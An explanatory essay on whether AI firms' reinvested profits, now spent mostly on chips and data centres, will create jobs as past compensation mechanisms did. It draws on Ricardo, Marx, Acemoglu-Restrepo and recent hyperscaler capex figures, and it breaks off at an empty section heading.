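# When Reinvested AI Profits Buy More Compute Instead of More Workers

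## What is the claim about reinvested profits, and why does compute put it in doubt?

When a machine takes over work that people used to do, its owner saves money. Since the early nineteenth century, economists have argued that much of this saving returns to workers, because firms invest their extra profits and customers spend what they save on cheaper goods, and both create new jobs. *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries* (Vivarelli, 2012) lists six such "compensation mechanisms": investment out of extra profits, jobs in making the machines, lower prices, lower wages (which make hiring cheaper), higher incomes for workers who share in the gains, and new products.

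AI has reopened the argument because the companies that earn money from it are putting so much of that money into compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. At a Goldman Sachs conference, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, used the word to mean chips, data centres and the other hardware that drives AI models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets like these that a company will use for years, as opposed to wages and monthly bills. The few companies that build the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are called hyperscalers.

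### The claim at its strongest

The historical record is reassuring about jobs. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, the labour economist David Autor (2015) asks why automation has not wiped out most jobs. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Yet Autor points out that the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, and that unemployment went up and down with the business cycle without any long-run increase. The Washington think tank CEPA goes further, claiming that automation has never permanently raised unemployment or caused a lasting shift of income from workers to owners of capital.

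There is also reason to expect this, because people's wants grow with their incomes. John Maynard Keynes predicted that automation would lead to a 15-hour working week, and Fortune (2026) recounts a recent version of the standard reply, that people found new things to want instead. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have had the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Hardly anyone chooses to do so. People spend the extra income on things like restaurant meals, haircuts and medical care, and other people earn a living by providing them. Economists call the opposite assumption, that there is only so much work to go round, the lump-of-labour fallacy.

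In this account, automation can lead to new jobs through reinvested profit as well as consumer spending. Kevin Maney's *The Problem With All the Noise About AI and Jobs* uses petrol stations as an example. Self-service pumps replaced the attendants, but station owners used the extra profit to add mini-marts, which needed clerks, and to build more stations, which needed more pumps. The pump makers hired engineers and sales staff. Drivers, meanwhile, had a little more money for phones and fish tacos. The anecdote illustrates both routes but doesn't show that the new jobs outnumbered the old ones.

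Autor does not call any of this a law. According to him, no economic principle guarantees that every adult will be able to earn a living with only a sound mind and good character.

### The doubt about compute

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this doubt in an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research organisation Epoch. Patel suggested that in the past, rich people's investments needed workers to carry them out, but that in future robots could do all of that work, and only the owners' consumption would involve other people.

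*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Patel, observes that a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. So when capital owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each pair of hands earns more. On this view, accumulating capital has tended to raise wages whether or not the owners cared about workers. But if AI and robots become good enough to be the hands as well as the hammers, owners can keep adding machines without running short of hands to use them.

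The same essay also describes a case where AI makes the economy far more productive but some important goods and services still depend on people. Demand for labour then soars, and workers' share of income could even grow. The doubt therefore depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all the work that needs doing, not just on AI being powerful.

Omer Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe AI as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation. It does the tasks a worker would do, but a company can own it, copy it and buy more of it. They call the point at which the income from machines can pay for further automation, without any help from workers' savings, "automation breakaway". Theirs is a theoretical paper and it gives no evidence that any economy is near that point. Still, Friar (2026), in *A business that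 scales with the value of intelligence*, describes a loop of this general shape inside one company: better models bring in more customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". (Friar is talking about revenue, which is not the same as profit.)

### Where $100 of extra profit goes

Suppose a furniture maker uses AI to run its ordering and accounts, and its profit rises by $100. Tax aside, the company can do roughly four things with the money.

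The company could spend the whole $100 on hiring, perhaps paying a carpenter for a few more hours. The carpenter would spend most of it, and some of that would become pay for people who work in shops and cafés.

It could give the money to its shareholders, either as a dividend, which is a cash payment, or through a buyback, in which the company buys some of its own shares. After a buyback, the remaining shareholders each own a slightly larger part of the company. Neither method pays anyone for working. If a shareholder spends the money on a new kitchen, a joiner and a plumber earn some of it. If the shareholder buys other shares, the cash passes to the seller, who can also spend it or invest it. Trammell notes that share ownership is even more unequal than wealth in general, and that the rich save more of their income than the poor do, so a good part of the $100 will probably be invested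 again.

A furniture company could reinvest $100 of profit in a new factory. The money goes first to a construction firm and to the sellers of steel, cement and saws, who each pay their own workers, suppliers and owners. If you trace the payments back far enough, nearly all of the $100 becomes either workers' pay or owners' income. Economists can add up the part that ends as pay, including pay at the suppliers, to get the labour content of the investment. Once the factory opens, it also needs machine operators, cleaners and drivers, whose wages come out of furniture sales for as long as it runs. Over the years, this second round of pay can be much bigger than the first.

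Or the company could buy compute, either as its own servers or as time on the servers of a hyperscaler, which then builds more data centres. The building stage looks a lot like the factory. Electricians, construction crews, technicians in chip plants and the owners of the chip companies all earn something. In the interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that nothing has yet been completely automated, if you look down the supply chain to how people made the machines. The difference comes once the servers are running. A data centre needs staff, but it produces answers to customers, computer code and finished paperwork, work that the furniture maker might otherwise have hired someone to do. The money it earns can go into more servers.

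Some companies already describe their budgets as a choice between paying staff and buying compute. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees that the company has two major cost centers, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that more capital for one leaves less for the other, according to Quartz (2026). Michelle Chapman (2026), in *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*, lists firms that have tied job cuts or slower hiring to AI. But Meta is also paying more for AI experts, and Pinterest said it was moving resources into AI-focused roles, so the choice is not simply between people and chips. A company's own explanation for its layoffs is also weak evidence. Imas worries that firms may cut staff partly to avoid looking behind the times on AI. Even when the explanation is true, any money Meta moves from payroll to a data centre builder partly becomes other workers'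 pay.

### The four conditions

The $100 can get to workers through investment or through spending, and it can go astray on either route. For the historical claim to hold in full, four things have to be true:

1. Firms, or their owners, reinvest the profits.
2. Workers earn pay from making the new capital.
3. Running the new capital takes workers.
4. Spending elsewhere in the economy creates work that people still do best.

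Critics have long attacked the reinvestment condition. Vivarelli explains that the standard argument assumes firms immediately invest all their extra profits, but Marx and Keynes gave reasons to think they might not. For example, a firm that is pessimistic about the future may hold on to its cash. With AI, this looks like the safest of the four conditions, at least while companies are as keen on compute as Friar and Zuckerberg sound. The problem with AI arises after firms have reinvested their profits.

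Wages from making new capital were never going to fully replace the wages lost to it. Marx objected, in a passage Vivarelli quotes, that a machine is profitable only if making it takes far fewer people than it replaces. Labour-saving methods also spread to the factories that make the machines. Making compute still provides some of these wages today, because people put up the buildings and work in the chip plants, and it would stop doing so only if machines took over that work as well.

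AI is most likely to break the claim at the condition that new capital needs workers to run it. Even ordinary investment can fall short of replacing all the lost jobs. Vivarelli notes that capital-intensive investments, which go mostly to equipment rather than staff, can replace only some of them. But a lathe needs an operator, so a company that bought more lathes had to find more operators. A company that buys more compute doesn't need more operators for the tasks that AI can do. The condition can therefore fail for one kind of work at a time, well before AI can do everything, and the work of people who do the remaining tasks may become more valuable.

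The remaining source of new jobs is spending elsewhere. Even if compute needed nobody to run it, its owners would still have incomes and customers would still save money on cheaper goods, and if they spent this money on things that people do best, that would create jobs. This is how farm workers' children ended up in offices. But a tractor couldn't do office work, whereas an AI system that can do the old job may be able to learn the new one too. A Quartz (2026) article on the history of automation likewise says that the historical pattern breaks if AI speeds up the loss of old tasks without a matching burst of new ones. New products also differ in how much work they create. In Vivarelli's example, the car created far more than the home computer did. One reply is that people will always want some things from other people, such as a live concert or a diagnosis delivered in person by a doctor,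 but how much of their income they will spend on these things is an open question.

So the claim could still hold if only the third condition failed, but it would be in serious doubt if the fourth failed too.

### Jobs, wages and the labour share

People who argue about whether AI will be "good for workers" often mean different things. They may mean the number of people with paid work, or the level of wages, which is what a job pays, preferably measured by what the money will buy. They may also mean the labour share, which is the fraction of an economy's output that goes to workers as pay. For the United States, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) defines the labour share as labour compensation divided by output, both in current dollars. On the simplest accounting, the rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of buildings, land, machines and companies.

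The three are connected by arithmetic:

labour share = (number of jobs × average pay) ÷ output

So wages can rise while the labour share falls. For example, a small town with ten workers might produce $1,000,000 worth of goods a year, then automate and increase its output by half while prices stay the same.

| | Before | After, all jobs kept | After, three jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
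| Jobs | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| Total pay | $600,000 | $750,000 | $560,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 50% | 37% |

In the middle column, every worker gets a 25 percent raise, but the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent because output grows by 50 percent. The owners' income rises from $400,000 to $750,000. In the last column, the average wage is even higher, but three people have lost their jobs and workers as a group take home less than before.

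Economists have found both patterns in their theories. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), for instance, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026)

 is a paper in which wages rise and the labour share falls at the same time, across a whole range of assumptions, because output grows faster than the wage. Edhan and Hellman describe something closer to the last column: near full automation, total pay can shrink because there are fewer jobs for people, while pay in the jobs that survive holds steady or rises.

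In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018), David Autor and Anna Salomons studied 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs, but gains in the industries that bought from them, and in demand across the economy, made up for the losses. The industries with faster productivity growth also paid a smaller share of their income to workers, and no rise elsewhere offset that. This is in tension with CEPA's statement that income has never shifted to capital for long, although some economists attribute part of the measured fall in the labour share to changes in accounting. Autor and Salomons measured technology by overall productivity growth, which combines robots and software with every other improvement, so their results can't show whether a particular technology, such as AI, is harder on workers than earlier ones.

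## Why did reinvested profits create jobs in the past?

"Compensation theory" was Karl Marx's name for the argument that machines make up for the jobs they destroy, which he rejected. *Innovation and Employment* (Vivarelli, 2007) examines each way the money could create new jobs and explains what can go wrong.

### The routes back to work

When a mill owner installs a machine that saves on wages, competition passes most of the saving to customers. Rivals install the same machine, the price of cloth falls, and people buy more cloth or spend the difference on something else. But Malthus, Sismondi and John Stuart Mill all noted that the dismissed weavers stop spending first. Cheaper cloth has to make up for that lost demand before it can add any. If a few large firms control the trade, they may not cut their prices much.

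Until the price falls, the mill owner keeps the saving as extra profit and can invest it. Spending on compute has put in doubt whether such investment will create jobs. The extra profit was always temporary, because competition passes the saving on to customers through lower prices, which leaves the owner less to invest.

Making the machines also creates some work. But Vivarelli points out that firms mostly buy new machines to replace obsolete ones, and he thinks those purchases don't make up for any of the jobs lost.

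Workers can also gain part of the saving through higher pay. In the 1950s and 1960s, unions won pay that rose with productivity, workers spent it on mass-produced goods, and firms expanded to supply them. Vivarelli thinks this effect has weakened since then, because labour markets have become more competitive and pay depends less on sharing the gains. Falling wages can also save jobs, but they reduce spending. He considers new products the most powerful offset to job losses, even though they often take sales from old ones.

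### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo long believed that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would find others, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. He withdrew this opinion in "On Machinery", a chapter that was new in the 1821 version of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. There he argued that total capital can stay the same while the part of it that pays wages shrinks.

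His example is a capitalist with £20,000 who runs a farm and also makes necessities. Buildings and tools account for £7,000, and the other £13,000 pays the year's wages. The workers spend their wages on food and goods that he sells them, and by the end of the year they have produced £15,000 worth of new food and goods. That leaves him a profit of £2,000, or 10 percent of his capital. One year, he has half his workers build a machine instead.

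| | Ordinary year | Year he builds the machine | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and goods produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of new machine | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year he has a machine worth £7,500, food and goods worth another £7,500, and the old buildings and tools. He takes out his usual £2,000 to live on. His capital still comes to £20,000, but only £5,500 of it can pay wages. That is £7,500 less than before, and the people it used to employ are out of work. The remaining workers, using the machine, need to produce only £7,500 of goods for him to earn the same profit as before.

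This is a problem for the argument that reinvested profits create jobs. The capitalist hoards nothing and pays the full £13,000 in wages in the year he builds the machine, so that year alone would suggest that nobody lost a job because of it. Jobs are lost a year later, because running the machine takes fewer people than the same money used to employ.

Ricardo imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought inventions usually arrive gradually and mostly affect what people do with new savings, not the capital that already pays workers. Machines also make goods cheaper, so an owner can save more while living as well as before, and the extra saving leads to more hiring. He expected the demand for labour to keep growing as capital grew, but more slowly than capital did.

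Ricardo also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and take all its jobs with it. Capital that stayed at home had to create some work, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and people had to make the machines too. Those are two of the four conditions, and Ricardo treated both as facts.

Ricardo came closer to the modern worry in a short passage about horses. A farmer with a hundred men might find that the food for fifty of them could feed horses instead, and that the horses would give him a bigger harvest. The fifty men would still lose their jobs unless the farmer's income rose enough to keep both them and the horses. Workers can therefore lose even when total output rises, whereas in his machine example they suffer because it falls.

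Economists soon disagreed about how special the machine example was. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), accepted that machinery could lower general wages in only two cases. Building the machine might take workers away from producing the goods that workers buy, which is Ricardo's case, or the machine might use up more of those goods than it produced, which is roughly the danger with horses. Much later, Freni and Salvadori, in *Ricardo on Machinery*, reworked the arithmetic with modern production theory. They found that it holds if the machine makes something that isn't a direct or indirect ingredient of everything else, or if it improves farming without changing the methods on the poorest land in use. The example is therefore sound but narrow, showing that reinvestment doesn't always restore the lost jobs, but not that it usually fails to.

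### Marx's carpet factory

James Mill, John Stuart Mill and several other economists taught that a machine that displaces workers always frees enough capital to employ them again. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx answered with the example of a carpet factory that employs 100 workers at £30 a year each and uses £3,000 of raw material, for a total of £6,000. The owner dismisses half of the workers and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine. He still spends £6,000, so he has no savings left to rehire anyone. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the other £500 would employ about 16 of the 50 dismissed workers, or fewer, because some of it would have to buy materials.

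The mechanics who build the machine earn only part of the £1,500, because the price also covers materials and their employer's profit. Once they finish, this factory has no more work for them until the machine wears out, so they stay busy only if other carpet makers keep replacing workers with machines. The dismissed workers no longer spend their £1,500 a year on food and clothes, so other people may lose their jobs too.

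The best reply to Marx builds on his own remark about wear. Suppose the machine lasts ten years. From the second year on, the factory spends £3,000 on materials, £1,500 on wages and, averaged out, £150 a year towards the next machine. That is £1,350 a year less than it used to spend on the same quantity of carpets. Each year this saving goes to the owner as profit or to customers as cheaper carpets. At the old wage it would pay 45 people, if all of it went on wages. Marx accepted that dismissed workers might find new jobs, but he insisted that new capital looking for investment would employ them, never the capital that had paid them before. The yearly saving is one source of that new capital, so the disagreement is smaller than the tone of *Capital* suggests.

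How much new capital it takes is a matter of arithmetic. In another of his examples a business lays out £500 a week and spends three-fifths of it on wages of £1 a head, so it employs 300 people. Machinery cuts the wage part to one-fifth and the workforce to 100. The business then has to triple in size, to £1,500 a week, just to get back to 300 workers. At £2,000 it employs 400, more than ever, although the same sum would have employed 1,200 under the old methods. In general:

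number of workers = capital laid out × share spent on wages ÷ wage

Reinvestment adds jobs only while total capital grows faster than the share of it spent on wages shrinks. Marx thought this had happened in British factories during the periods between bursts of technical change. If the wage share of capital ever got close to zero, no realistic rate of reinvestment would be fast enough to add jobs.

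Machines first created work for cotton weavers and then replaced them. Machine spinning made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers had all the work they could do, and their earnings rose. People crowded into the trade until, by Marx's figures, the weavers and their families numbered 800,000. Power looms then took over the work. By 1861 British textile factories employed 230,654 power-loom weavers, many of them women and children. Demand for coal, iron and machines created jobs elsewhere, but five new industries of the machine age (gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways) employed only 94,145 people in England and Wales. The census of the same year counted 1,208,648 servants, slightly more than all the workers in textile factories and mines combined. Marx took this as evidence that the extra wealth was going to employ servants, which he regarded as a revival of domestic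 slavery.

Some of the extra demand produced no wages. Cheap spinning created a huge market for American cotton, which enslaved people grew. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from 697,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1861.

### Following the tasks

The nineteenth-century writers mostly explained job creation by tracing where capital went, while many economists now look at the tasks involved in production. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how making a shirt takes many tasks, including design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and marketing. People do some of these and machines do others. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, and other inventions add new tasks that people do better than machines.

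An industry's total pay equals its value added (the value of its output minus the cost of the materials it buys) multiplied by the labour share. Automation cuts costs, so value added grows and firms want more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Automation also takes tasks away from workers, which always lowers the industry's labour share. They call this the displacement effect. New tasks for workers raise the labour share again, which they call the reinstatement effect.

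In their model, tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that people are best at towards the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily capital replaces labour) is 1, the labour share is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, workers receive 60 percent of value added. If an invention raises I to 0.5, their share falls to 50 percent, and total pay falls unless value added grows by at least 20 percent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, the share returns to 60 percent.

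The most impressive inventions aren't necessarily the worst for workers, because they also raise output the most. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about "so-so technologies" such as automated customer service, which take over people's tasks without saving much money. Automation also helps workers more where wages are high and labour is scarce, because each automated task saves more money.

Reinvested profits add to capital, and in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo count capital accumulation among the forces that raise demand for labour. Another is improving machines that already do a task, which displaces no additional workers. But they describe new labour-intensive tasks as a more powerful force than either.

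### Where the farm workers went

American farming shows these effects working together. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labour share in farming fell from 33 to 17 percent. Farming was about a third of the economy, so this would have hurt workers badly if nothing else had changed, but total demand for labour rose.

Reinvested profits created jobs partly because economic activity moved from farms to industry, where workers received about half of value added. In 1870, workers' share of each dollar of value added was roughly three times as large in industry as in farming. The labour share within industry was also rising, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo take that rise as a sign of new jobs, and they point to growth in farm equipment factories, cotton mills and, later, offices.

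American workers left farming over generations. According to Quartz, farming employed 16 percent of the American workforce in 1945 and 4 percent in 1970. The people who left, and their descendants, went into manufacturing, services and professions that hadn't existed when the tractor was introduced.

Reinvestment was part of this shift, because mills and offices needed investment before anyone could work in them. But reinvestment helped workers because they were moving into industries that were more labour-intensive than farming. If the money had gone into an industry that paid workers only 17 percent of its value added, as farming did by then, the shift would have done little for them.

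### The balance since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo also measured these forces in the American economy after the Second World War. They split the growth of the private sector's wage bill per person into parts.

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

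The remaining small differences come mostly from shifts between industries and changes in the relative cost of labour and capital. In the first four decades, machines took over a lot of work, but new tasks added almost exactly as much, and total pay grew about as fast as output. After 1987, machines displaced labour faster while new tasks restored it more slowly. The gap of 0.35 percent a year reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent over the thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced demand for labour by about 1.1 percent a year.

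Slower productivity growth did even more to reduce wage bill growth, accounting for 0.86 of the 1.17-point slowdown, against 0.34 for the worse balance of tasks. Shifts between industries also did not help as they had in the farming era, because the expanding service industries had a labour share similar to that of the shrinking factories.

A weakness of these estimates is that nobody observed the tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share, removed the part that wages and the cost of capital could explain, and called any remaining fall displacement and any remaining rise reinstatement. The remainder could also reflect other influences on the labour share, such as firms' power to hold down wages or push up prices. As a check, they showed that the falls tended to occur in industries with more robots and routine jobs, and the rises in industries with more new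 job titles.

### Jobs with new names

Job titles offer a more direct way to look for new tasks. Every decade, the US Census Bureau updates an index of about 35,000 titles, which it uses to classify the jobs people write on their census forms. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023) compared successive editions, excluded titles that had only been reworded, and kept those that added a specialism, a tool or a qualification. Airplane designers entered the index in 1950 and fingernail technicians in 2000. The paper estimates that roughly 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940, including 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

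The 60 percent is a rough estimate. The Census Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title, so the estimate assumes that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held them. In the full records of 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in new jobs, but less than in proportion. Census staff also add a title to the index only once it has become common. Sommeliers, for example, worked in America long before they were added in 2010. So a good deal of the new work is old work that has split into specialisms.

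For reinvested profits, it matters more where the new job titles came from. Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents with descriptions of jobs. They counted an invention as automation if it resembled what workers do, like a 1976 mail-processing machine for people who handled mail, and as augmentation if it improved what an occupation produces, like a solar power system for electrical engineers. Occupations that received more augmentation patents gained more new titles and more jobs. Automation patents produced no new titles and reduced employment.

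The result held in a further test that used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to isolate the effect of the inventions, since inventors may simply be drawn to growing occupations. Demand had a separate effect. New job titles appeared faster where a changing population needed more of a service, and more slowly where Chinese imports hurt sales. So when a company put its profits into automation, the next kind of job for the people it replaced came from other inventions and from customers who wanted more of what people were making, not from the automation itself.

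Many of the displaced workers ended up worse off. Until 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, where Americans without a degree have found most of their new work. The paper also finds that job losses from automation have grown since 1980 while gains from augmentation have not, though its measures are too rough to settle the question.

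New work also has to keep appearing. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new work supports workers' income because it requires expertise that few people have yet, and that this helps explain why the labour share held up for so long. According to a summary from MIT, the extra pay is four times higher for new work linked to technology than for other new work. But the extra pay fades as other people learn the skills, as *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) describes.

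### Which condition did most of the work

Most of the new jobs came from the fourth condition, that spending elsewhere creates work which people still do best. In Autor and Salomons's data, the gains that made up for job losses came from customer industries and from higher spending in general, neither of which requires the automating industry to hire anyone back. Nothing offset the damage to the labour share. Autor and Salomons found that productivity growth did no such damage in the 1970s but did more and more in later decades, largely because wages responded less and less.

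Studies that compare the routes directly also tend to rank reinvestment behind lower prices and higher incomes. Vivarelli and two co-authors estimated the routes together for the United States, Italy, France and Japan between 1965 and 1993. Lower prices and higher incomes did the most to offset job losses, while the other routes, including new investment, were weaker and depended on each country's institutions. New products created significant numbers of jobs only in the United States. In a British simulation for 1985 to 1995, which Vivarelli also describes, new investment and lower prices were the most effective routes, but they made up for only 280,000 of the lost jobs and left another 288,000 uncompensated.

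The third condition, that running the new capital takes workers, reduced job losses more than it reversed them. Power looms needed weavers, but far fewer for each yard of cloth, so an industry could keep its workforce only by selling much more. Some industries did so for some decades, but in the industries that Autor and Salomons studied, sales didn't grow enough on average to prevent job losses.

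Reinvestment was necessary to create jobs, but it was never enough on its own. In Ricardo's example, a capitalist keeps his whole capital of £20,000 in the business, yet more than half of his wage fund disappears. Without new capital, though, there would have been no mills for farm workers to move to, and in Marx's arithmetic growing capital brings the workers back. Whether reinvestment created jobs depended on whether the new workplaces needed people. That need came from tasks the machines left undone, new kinds of work and customers with money to spend.

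It also makes a single company's success poor evidence for the claim. Firms that innovate and expand usually do add staff, as two economists found for French manufacturers between 1986 and 1990. But across whole industries, they found that the jobs firms gained through better production methods were taken from competitors, with a net loss overall, and that only new products added jobs.

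## How much money is going into chips and data centres, and who pays?

In the past, reinvested profits created jobs when the money went into workplaces that needed people. The largest technology companies now put most of their investment into data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $251 billion in the whole of 2024.

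| Capex, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (company guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| All four | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

Guidance is what a company tells investors to expect. The 2025 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, an annual review on Fitzgerald's blog, Platformonomics. Most of the company figures for 2023 and 2024 are approximate because they are calculated from the growth rates in that review. The columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

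The boom began in 2024. In 2022 the four companies and Oracle, a smaller cloud company, spent $162 billion between them, according to Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time*. The next year Meta and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out Amazon's computing capacity, cut back. Epoch AI estimates that capex at the same five companies grew by 72 percent a year from the middle of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months.

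Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) put all American business investment, including offices, factories, machines and software, at $4.3 trillion a year. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 equals about 17 percent of that, although they spend some of the money abroad.

The totals depend on what each company counts. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) puts Amazon's 2025 capital spending at $128 billion, about $7 billion less than the figure in the table. Accounting can also make spending seem to fall. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres last from 15 years to 25, which means more of its future leases will fall outside capital spending. Its guidance dropped from $190 billion to $175 billion,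 but Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) points out that the planned spending stayed the same. A further cut to $170 billion in October reflected a real delay, because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

### The forecasts for 2027

The companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars unless the AI market slows.

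The research firm TrendForce follows nine cloud companies: the American four, Oracle, and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In May, TrendForce (2026) expected them to spend about $830 billion in 2026. By October it forecast $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. An earlier TrendForce forecast for 2027 was about $1.3 trillion.

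The forecasts have kept rising, but the companies' spending could still fall short of them. Suppliers may not deliver on time, as Microsoft found, and investors may object. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, and Alphabet's also dropped sharply after its report.

### More chips or dearer chips?

Higher prices account for part of the increase. TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft originally planned to spend in 2026 to more expensive components. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft's spending would have grown by about 40 percent from 2025 instead of 61 percent. In July, Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips, which hold the data that a processor is working on, had become more expensive. Alphabet also raised its guidance that month, mainly because suppliers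 were delivering capacity sooner.

If higher prices took up 13 percent of all four companies' 2026 spending, as in Microsoft's original plan, their combined capex would have grown by about half in real terms rather than three-quarters. The effect of higher prices could be larger, because the companies had probably allowed for some price rises in their first plans.

The chip market shows the same pattern. Gartner (2026) forecasts that chip makers' revenue will grow by 92 percent in 2026 to $1.6 trillion, with memory making up more than half of it. That growth comes from both more chips and higher prices, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) describes a shortage of memory for AI and a record profit margin of 72 percent at Samsung. Paying more for the same memory chip adds no compute and no work for the people who install it.

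### Are these AI profits?

Companies are paying for data centres mostly with money from their older businesses rather than savings AI has already made, and they hope the machines will be profitable later.

Meta is the clearest case. It earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta uses AI to choose which posts and adverts people see, so some of that money came from AI. Advertisers also paid 14 percent more per advert than a year earlier. But Meta's accounts don't show how much it would have earned without AI. Its new AI agent, Muse, needs so much compute that Meta expects it to make a profit only after running costs have fallen by more than 90 percent and its revenue has grown.

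Amazon earns money from AI more directly, by renting out compute, but not nearly enough to pay for what it is building. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter and an operating profit of $17.8 billion, according to Amazon (2026). In the same quarter, by Fitzgerald's count, it spent $51.1 billion on new equipment and buildings, which is more than its total sales, including those from services unrelated to AI, such as storage.

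The rest of Amazon helps to cover the gap. Amazon (2026) reports an operating profit of $80.0 billion for 2025, of which $45.6 billion came from AWS and $34.3 billion from its North American and international businesses, which are mostly retail. Amazon doesn't publish its profit from adverts, but Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports advertising sales of $19.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly twice the operating profit of the two retail divisions in that quarter, so adverts probably provide a good part of those divisions' profit.

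Microsoft and Alphabet have large cloud businesses as well as older sources of profit. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, had sales of $33.2 billion in the third quarter, 48 percent more than a year earlier, and the whole company made an operating profit of $45.9 billion, according to a Chinese-language report, 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft's capital expenditure for the quarter was $45.2 billion. Alphabet's cloud division provided 18 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and was growing 63 percent a year. Neither company's results show how much of its profit comes from AI.

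Some AI gains are increases in the value of an investment, which provide cash for buying chips only if the owner sells the investment or borrows against it. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a net profit of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, most of it from its stake in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Over the year to that June, Amazon spent $7.6 billion more than it took in.

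The AI companies are also customers of their own investors. Anthropic has committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips and has made similar pledges to Google and Microsoft, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a stake, has signed a new agreement with AWS. These cloud sales are real, but part of the money may come from investors instead of people who pay to use AI, so sales figures alone can't show that revenue from AI users already covers the cost of expansion.

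The companies also count benefits inside their own businesses. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who use its AI shopping assistant Rufus are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. People who ask a shopping assistant for help may already be more likely to buy, so Rufus may not account for the whole difference. In March 2026, S&P Global judged that analysts "cannot yet draw a line between AI investments and appreciable returns".

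Advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services still pay for a large part of these companies' new compute, so the companies have not yet reached Edhan and Hellman's "automation breakaway". But operating profit at AWS rose by 55 percent in a year, so that could change.

### When the profits run short

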